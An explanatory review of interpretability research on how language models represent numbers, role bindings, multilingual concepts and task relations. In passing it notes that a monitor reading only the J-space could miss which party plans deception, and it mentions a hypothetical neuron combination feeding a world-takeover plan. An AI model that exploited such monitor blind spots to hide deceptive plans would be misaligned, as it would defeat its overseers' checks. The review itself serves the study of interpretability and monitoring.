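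Models can also represent numbers along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line along a curve that bends through several dimensions. This curve can keep similar counts close together and give distant counts clearly different vectors, without the very long activations that a straight line would need.

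These findings show that a concept with many values can need several directions. They don't rule out reading concepts with linear methods, because each circle or curve lies within a small number of dimensions.

### Who chases whom?

"The cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" contain the same concepts, so a plain sum of concept vectors would be the same for both. To represent the difference, a model has to bind each filler (here, an animal) to a role (chaser or chased).

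One way to do this is a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector to make a grid of numbers, then adds the grids for all the pairs. Let "cat" be (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1), "chaser" (1, 0) and "chased" (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{cat chases dog} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dog chases cat} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

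Multiplying a grid by the "chaser" vector gives its first column, which is "cat" for the first sentence and "dog" for the second.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this arrangement by themselves. In their method, DISCOVER, the researchers first guess which roles a network uses. DISCOVER then learns a vector for each filler and role, along with a linear map from the grid to the network's coordinates, to approximate the network's activations as closely as possible. The researchers then replace the real activations with these approximations and check whether the network still gives the right output.

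In small recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters, the substitutes whose roles specified each letter's position from both ends produced the entire correct output for at least 99.98% of lists in each of ten training runs. Giving every letter the same role worked poorly in these networks, but it worked well in networks that sorted letters alphabetically, for which the original order is irrelevant. So the method doesn't find structure in every network.

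In their main test, McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, they replaced the activations for every token that varied between prompts. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy with the replacement activations was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on all six tasks.

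They then edited single pairs of a word and its grammatical role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective describing the subject. If the edit worked, GPT-OSS would respond as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model made the expected change in 90.3% of cases on average.

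| Edit | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |

Most of the edits that McCoy and colleagues describe in detail worked at least 95% of the time, so the others must have averaged below 90%. When they edited only the activations at the token in question, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. The model apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word's position and spreads information about its role over other positions.

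A model could instead have an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cat as chaser" and "cat as chased", so that the vectors for some pairs would not help predict the vectors for others. To test this, the researchers withheld some pairs while fitting DISCOVER, for example by never showing it C in third position. Without systematic binding, the best strategy for a list with three unfamiliar pairs is to put the three leftover letters in the empty slots at random, which is right one time in six. DISCOVER did much better than chance in nearly all the small networks and on large language models' activations at the full stops of sentences.

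McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a good match doesn't show which roles a network distinguishes, because a detailed set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. Their sentences also came from a fixed grammar, so natural text could be harder to approximate. Still, the successful edits are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses something close to role-filler pairs on these tasks.

This limits what a single vector for "polite" can do. If the model represents politeness differently for subjects and objects, a difference-of-means vector computed from texts containing both will average the two representations. Adding that vector to the model's activations on "The economists stopped the tourists" might make politeness more prominent without specifying whether the economists or the tourists are polite.

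A list of active concepts has the same limitation. The J-lens finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction that makes the model more likely to say it, and the J-space is the set of sparse combinations of those directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* left open whether the J-space includes roles, meaning who did what to whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. They varied roles separately from word order, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which noun came first.

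Linear probes identified roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. Probes on the J-space component alone scored close to chance, below probes on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Steering along a role direction could change which participant the model named, but it altered the underlying binding no more than control vectors did. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions specifically damaged binding in only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. A monitor that read only the J-space would therefore probably confuse "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model", even when the rest of the activation distinguishes them.

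### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually orthogonal directions, so a model would soon run out even if each concept used only one. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

Three concepts can be represented in two dimensions by vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to each other. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore causes little error when concepts rarely occur together, and more when they often do. The errors are smaller in high-dimensional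 spaces, which can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions than they have dimensions.

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT looked for superposition in the output layers of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, every token had a representation, and the overlaps shrank in proportion to the model's width, as their theory predicted. Some overlap is unavoidable in these layers because the models have many more tokens than dimensions, so it is more informative that they represented even rare tokens. We can't infer from this whether abstract concepts in the middle layers overlap in the same way.

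### Does each neuron have one main job?

Much of the case for superposition came from neurons, the individual units inside a multilayer perceptron. Some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these polysemantic. The best-known one, in the image model InceptionV1, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain this, since a model with more concepts than neurons must use some neurons for several concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features.

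On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. The V-shape explanation is better than a list of objects because it predicts how the neuron will respond to new images.

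Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. His example, in extracts from the essay on the blog thezvi, is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Recursive generalization groups concepts that are related, whereas superposition would group them because they seldom occur together.

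His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity, called poles, separately. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main role, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related roles. The other 2–4% remain unexplained.

In GPT-2 XL, an older model, the share of neurons that researchers can interpret depends heavily on the method. Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons in 2023, but he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error of about four percentage points is too small to explain the difference. Better tools may explain much of it, but the standard for success also changed, and thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B as a direct comparison.

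According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In the "Do it yourself" example, each link in the chain is reasonable, but with enough links almost any two concepts could count as related. The audit would be more convincing if people who saw only a neuron's description could predict when it fires, including its weaker activations. Goodfire's November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reportedly does something similar, predicting neurons' firing from written descriptions with 95% accuracy.

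Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture of the network. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Even if every neuron had only one function, a concept could still depend on many neurons. Cammarata expects "deception" to consist of finer parts that researchers will have to find by studying the network. If so, a single vector for deception would mix those parts in proportions that depend on the texts researchers used to build it.

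## Do different languages share the same concepts inside a model?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found many of the same features at work in each language. Most studies of open models find that languages share concepts in the middle layers, but their conclusions differ on how much English shapes those concepts.

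### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This tool resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons instead of reconstructing the model's activations. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced each other and the answer, and removed the parts that had little effect.

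The three graphs are very similar. In each, features for "opposite" and for "small" in the sense of size together activate features for "large", and all of these features respond to many languages. Other features track the language of the prompt, partly from its opening quotation mark, and determine the language in which the model produces the word for "large".

The researchers had grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence on the answer to remain in all three graphs, so the computations differed more than we would conclude from the active features alone. The 27 also came from the part of the graph that looked shared, so we can't infer from them how much the model shares overall.

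Lindsey and colleagues then tested whether they could change each part of the computation separately.

| Part of the computation | Change | What the model then produced |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "opposite" to "synonym" | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "small" to "hot" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | one language's detection features to another's | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

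In the first two edits, the new features came from English prompts, but the model still answered the French prompt in French and the Chinese prompt in Chinese. If the features had represented English words, we would expect at least some answers in English.

The first edit required making the synonym features much more active than normal. The researchers set them to six times their activity on a real synonym prompt, and the answer changed in each language once they reached about four times that activity. This shows that the same features can control the answer in all three languages, but it is weaker evidence about how much the model relies on them at their normal strength. The features for "opposite" also seem to work partly by changing which tokens the attention heads read from, which the graphs can't show. The researchers got a satisfying explanation from the method for only about a quarter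 of the prompts they tried, so we can't tell from this successful example how typical it is.

### Measuring the overlap

To get beyond single prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For two versions with sets of active features $A$ and $B$, they computed the intersection over union:

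$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an English paragraph activates features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its French translation activates 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share three of the six features activated in total, so the overlap is 0.5. An unrelated French paragraph that activates 5, 7, 8 and 9 shares only one of eight with the English paragraph, so the overlap is 0.125. Feature 5 might respond to commas rather than meaning, which is why the researchers compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

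The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while translations shared many more features in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. We would expect this if larger models represent meaning more abstractly, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

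Jermyn and Gurnee reported in *Circuits Updates* (September 2025) that the overlap also rose with the length of the text. This could be an artefact of longer texts activating more features. If two texts each activated a random 10% of all features, they would share about 1% of all features out of the 19% activated by either text, an overlap of about 0.05. If each activated a random 50%, they would share 25% out of 75%, and the overlap would be 0.33 without any shared meaning. Alternatively, the model may build up a fuller, more language-independent representation as it processes more of the text.

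Jermyn and Gurnee separated these explanations by comparing single sentences, since last sentences are not longer on average than first ones. In English paragraphs and their French translations, the last sentences usually overlapped more than the first. When they paired sentences from unrelated texts, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. The second result is more informative because features that only mark a position late in a text would have increased the overlap between unrelated last sentences too, whereas topic-specific features would reduce it.

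The tests don't show how much of the original rise was an artefact, since both explanations could be partly right. Jermyn and Gurnee also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary results, like those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Changing the concept but not the language

Activation patching can test for shared concepts without a dictionary of features. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations and a sixth word to translate. The model had to translate "book" from German into Italian in one prompt, and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

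| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

By layer 12, the activation at the last token specifies the output language but not yet the concept. Patching at this layer therefore switches the output language to Italian, while later layers still read the concept "lemon" from the word's own position. After layer 16, the last-token activation also specifies the concept, so the patch replaces both.

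This shows that the language and the concept arrive at different layers, but the model could still represent "book" differently in each language and have a separate procedure for every pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average over $k$ prompts is

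$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging a model's activations for the same word across several languages preserves the concept and averages out the language-specific parts. If the model had an unrelated vector for "book" in each language, the average would be a mixture that no translation procedure could use. When researchers replaced the activations for the French word for "lemon" with the average for "book", Llama 2 produced "book" in Chinese with a higher probability than when they patched in activations from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts that all used the same two languages didn't help. The researchers saw the same improvement from averaging across languages in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, and found that models could also write a definition of the averaged concept.

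One weakness of the main test is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so one prompt contained the word the model was supposed to produce. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. They tested 398 concepts, roughly four times as many as earlier studies, on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, patching in the averaged concept still gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones.

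However, native speakers who checked the outputs found that some of the improvement had little to do with better translation. The Spanish *mañana* can mean "morning" or "tomorrow". Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging over languages removes the ambiguity and leaves the dominant sense. Similarly, EuroLLM normally copied the French *tour* into English unchanged, but with the averaged concept it gave the expected "tower". An average that the model can translate is still good evidence of a shared representation, but the size of the improvement is not a good measure of how much is shared, because it also depends on how ambiguous the test words are.

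### Grammar

A concept such as "book" refers to roughly the same thing in every language, but grammatical concepts such as "plural" and "past tense" are part of how a language works. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for these grammatical concepts in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and in Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each concept in each language, then found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

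For some grammatical concepts, the lists of most influential features overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 studied languages that have grammatical gender. Llama 3 and Aya had similar amounts of overlap, so a model apparently doesn't need a balanced mixture of languages to learn shared grammatical features. *The Same but Different* also found evidence that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes that English and Chinese share.

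Next, the researchers removed features from the activations and ran the probes again. When they removed all the multilingual features (those on the lists of at least two languages), the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Most of what the probes detect is therefore contained in a fairly small set of features.

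Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether the model itself uses these features by changing single features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely affected other grammatical properties. For some concepts, however, it often failed. The researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, often beyond the range that occurs naturally, and some features with a large effect on the probes had little effect on the translations.

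The autoencoders may make languages appear to share more features than they do, because they were trained on mostly English text. An autoencoder that processes very little Turkish in training may not learn any features specific to Turkish. The autoencoders reconstructed activations well in other languages, which lessens this concern, but the fairest comparison would use text balanced across languages.

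### Models trained on chosen mixtures

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained both the transcoders and the models, so they could control which languages each one processed. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

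They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across languages. With $p_l$ as the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With five languages, a feature that is active only on Arabic scores 0, and one that is equally active on all five scores 1.

In all four mixtures, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A model can therefore develop shared middle layers without a dominant language, English or otherwise.

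Harrasse and colleagues call this an architectural property, which may be too strong. Their four-layer models, trained on simple children's stories, didn't have the pattern, so it depends at least on depth or on the kind of text. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a concept, since a feature for full stops could be equally active in all five languages. The attribution graphs are better evidence that the shared features represent concepts. On prompts such as one asking for the last of the four seasons, groups of middle-layer features with related meanings were active across languages, and language-specific features near the end turned the result into a word. The largest model the team trained had about 178 million parameters, although Llama 3.2 1B had a similar pattern across its layers.

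### Is the shared space really English?

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues found signs that Llama 2 works partly in English. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a score for every token. When Llama 2 translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the top-scoring tokens made no sense in the first half of the layers. Then the English word "flower" became the most likely token, and the Chinese word 花 overtook it only near the end.

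The logit lens can only give tokens, so even a language-neutral concept has to appear as a word in some language. An English word in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first entry of an activation is the amount of the concept "flower" and the second is positive when the model should answer in Chinese. The output vector for "flower" is (1, 0) and the one for 花 is (0.8, 1). A middle-layer activation of (2, 0) contains the concept and nothing about any language, yet the lens scores "flower" at 2 and 花 at 1.6. Once a later layer has added the Chinese component, the activation is (2, 1), and the lens scores 花 at 2.6 and "flower" at 2.

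Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to English output words than to those of other languages. Output words in other languages depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual but English is the default output. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their own models and in Llama, where the dominant language had fewer features active on a large share of its tokens.

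Other results favour a larger role for English. According to *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), Schut and colleagues improved models' performance by injecting English representations, which suggests that models use English as an intermediate step. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that changing English representations even affects how models write computer code. Both findings are also compatible with a shared space, because an activation from an English prompt would contain the shared concept, and probably a clearer version of it if English is the language the model learned best.

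In a more direct comparison, Körner and colleagues patched in either the average activation over other languages or an activation from a prompt that copied an English word. If the shared space were English, the English activation should work best whatever the output language. It did early in training when the output was English. But when the output was Chinese or Russian, the average worked as well or better throughout, even though English made up half of the text for the first 90% of training.

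The evidence favours shared concepts over a hidden translation into English, at least for common nouns and simple grammar. But shared concepts can still be closer to one language than to others, and the training data determines which language that is. As the proportion of English in Harrasse and colleagues' training mixtures rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%.

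### Do other languages change English concepts?

If languages share concepts, learning one language could change the concepts used in another. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 40 small models that had the same design and training procedure. Some learned only English, and others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

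The researchers wanted to know, for example, whether also learning another language changes where a model places "wedding dress" between red and white. They first rotated one model's activations to match another's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. Then they compared where the two models placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red–white and individual–collective.

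In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language.

Adding a second language to a model's training is hard to do without changing something else. If a bilingual model trains for as long as an English-only model, it gets less English, and if it gets the same amount of English, it trains for longer. Mukherjee and colleagues tried both and found a difference between the bilingual and English-only models each time, but the median difference was two to three times larger when the bilingual models got less English. The missing English therefore probably explains some of that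 larger difference. The rest could come from the second language's own associations or from the extra training. Training a model on English plus extra text with no cultural associations, such as computer code, would help separate these two explanations.

### Rare languages and words without a translation

A model may share concepts between languages and still perform much worse in some languages than in others. Körner and colleagues studied EuroLLM at 26 stages of training and found that shared concepts appeared early, but that some languages connected to them better than others. Ordinary translation accuracy rose with a language's share of the training data, which was around 6% for French and Spanish and 1% for Estonian and Finnish. The model largely failed on Swahili and Welsh, which weren't in its training data. Cantonese wasn't in the data either, but the model translated it fairly well,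 probably because it is similar to Mandarin.

EuroLLM's accuracy in the less common languages improved in the last tenth of training, when its developers replaced translations to and from English with texts aligned across many languages. They also added more high-quality text then, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the aligned texts.

Arabic did worse in Harrasse and colleagues' models partly because of how the text was split into tokens. The researchers built their tokenizer from equal amounts of each language, but it still often broke Arabic words into small fragments. The first few layers had to reassemble these fragments before the model could process the words' meaning. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the last layers. This suggests that the model already had usable concepts and mainly needed better connections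 from them to that language's words.

Most of these experiments test concepts that have a translation, which makes sharing easier to find. Many concepts only partly match across languages. French *femme* means both "woman" and "wife", Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and nouns with the same meaning often differ in gender between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that sharing features in such cases saves space but could carry one language's associations into another. They add that it isn't clear how much sharing would be best.

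Dumas and colleagues didn't test words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of solitude and connection to nature in the woods. Averaging over languages wouldn't work for this word because it has no equivalents in other languages. Researchers could instead insert the activation for *Waldeinsamkeit* into an English prompt that asks for a definition. If the model described the feeling correctly, the representation would be usable outside German even though English has no word for it. A definition that mentioned only forests or only loneliness would suggest that some of the meaning was available only in German.

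## Does a concept keep its representation when the task format changes?

A model can represent "opposite" the same way in English and French but differently in open and multiple-choice questions. The main evidence comes from Opiełka and colleagues, who tested antonyms and other relations, building on earlier research into how models represent tasks.

### Function vectors

If you give a language model the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it infers from the examples that it should answer with the opposite of "clean". This is called in-context learning. In October 2023, two teams reported that models condense such examples into a single vector that represents the task.

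Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, saved the activation at the last arrow of a prompt with examples and inserted this "task vector" into a prompt with a new query word but no examples. The models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector, they got 10–20% of the answers right. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt showed verbs changing into the past tense but the inserted vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

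Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to a small number of attention heads. They summed these heads' average outputs for a task and called the result a function vector. They then added this vector to the model's activations on prompts containing only a query word. On queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, this raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The vectors also worked with 20 other layouts of the examples and in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym of x 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% of the time without it.

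Function vectors therefore looked like representations of the task itself, whatever the format, but in all these settings the model still had to produce the answer itself. Opiełka and colleagues set a harder test by including multiple-choice questions. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

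### Two ways to choose attention heads

To find the heads that cause correct answers, the researchers patched each head's average output on intact prompts, $\bar{a}$, into prompts with scrambled examples, $\tilde{p}$. The head's causal effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

If the model gave "dirty" a probability of 0.05 on the scrambled prompt and 0.25 after the patch, the effect would be 0.20. The researchers averaged each head's effect over prompts, relations and formats. Most heads had an effect near zero, and a few had a large one.

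To find heads that represent a relation consistently across formats, they used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. Suppose there were only four prompts, in this order: antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice, synonym open-ended and synonym multiple-choice. Two heads might have these similarity matrices (with invented numbers):

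$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.05 & 0.7 \\ 0.8 & 0.05 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A third matrix, $D$, has a 1 for every pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's concept score is the correlation between the entries of $S$ and $D$ below the diagonal:

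$$\text{concept score}(a) = \rho(S_a, D)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. In $S_1$, the two pairs with the same relation have the highest similarities (0.7 and 0.6), and the head scores 0.83, the maximum when all six similarities are different. In $S_2$, the two pairs with the same format have the highest similarities (0.8 and 0.7), and the head scores 0. In the real experiment, each head's score came from about 550,000 pairs.

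Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top few heads on each list. They kept the name "function vector" for the sum over the heads with the largest causal effects, and called the sum over the heads with the highest concept scores a "concept vector". In this section, we use "concept vector" in this narrower sense.

### Function vectors group by format

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts required the model to write out the chosen word, so the need to answer with a letter doesn't explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some information about the format,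 with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

However, nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a part. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all the parts at right angles. Two vectors with the same format but different relations then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, while two with the same relation but different formats have a similarity of 1/10. This is close to what the researchers found, but here the relation part is identical in both formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would reveal it.

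Another of their experiments suggests that Llama's function vectors contain something like this common part. The researchers patched heads' outputs from intact multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended prompts in English. Patching the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.41 when the outputs came from French open-ended prompts. Patching from English open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones raised it by at most 0.02, perhaps because choosing a letter takes further steps that no single head can restore.

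Other researchers have also found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what a vector does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors from the same dataset but different types of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but tended to work well on the same datasets. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors from eight wordings of each of 12 tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the most successful tasks lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the wording changed. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred. None of the wordings was multiple-choice, so these results are compatible with a failure to transfer between formats. But they are another reason to judge vectors, like probes,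 by how well they transfer rather than by their cosine similarity.

The lists of heads are easier to interpret. The last column below is our estimate of how many heads two random sets of 100 would share, given each model's total number of heads.

| Model | Shared heads in the two top 20s | Shared heads in the two top 100s | Expected by chance in the top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
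| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The two top-100 lists are mostly different, but they share about three to seven times as many heads as random sets would, so causal effect and consistency are related.

### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors' effects on prompts with conflicting examples. Each prompt mixed three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two English-to-French translations, and ended with a new word. When that word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French translation *salé*, and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector from one of the three formats. The table gives the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

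| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from English open-ended prompts worked slightly better than the concept vector. The function vector from French prompts promoted French opposites (the tokens are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*). The one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket, because the answers in those prompts looked like "(d)". The concept vector promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

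Results for the other relations followed a similar pattern to the single query "salty." The researchers steered the model with a vector from English open-ended prompts and, separately, with one from another format, then compared the resulting predictions. On average, the predictions differed less for concept vectors than for function vectors, and this advantage was larger for multiple choice than for French.

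The concept vectors also don't seem to be tied to English. When the test mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English, an antonym concept vector from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). Function vectors didn't separate the relation from the language. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of a French translation almost as much as those from French prompts did. These vectors apparently represent something like "answer in a foreign language".

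The way we search for a representation affects what we conclude. If we looked only for vectors with a large causal effect, we might conclude that Llama has no format-independent representation of "opposite", while looking only for vectors that stay consistent across formats might lead us to overestimate how much Llama relies on them.

### Concept vectors need examples to work with

Concept vectors have little effect when the prompt doesn't already contain the relation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) compared concept vectors with function vectors on prompts without examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, function vectors reached about 50% accuracy and concept vectors 14%. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 2%. On prompts with conflicting examples, concept vectors worked best at ten times their normal strength, and function vectors at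 normal strength.

In the 2026 paper, the researchers conclude that function vectors can make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't hint at, while concept vectors can only strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests. This also explains the Spanish result, where the concept vector strengthens the tendency to give an opposite and the prompt determines the language. But it makes the "salty" result less impressive, because the three antonym pairs in the prompt already pointed towards "sweet".

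The two papers differ on how well concept vectors transfer from multiple-choice prompts. In the 2025 paper, antonym vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect on open-ended prompts, while those from French prompts worked as well as those from English prompts. The 2025 vectors came from only three relations and always from three heads, so the difference may simply be due to a better choice of heads in the later paper. Even in the later paper, though, the multiple-choice vector had the weakest effect on "sweet".

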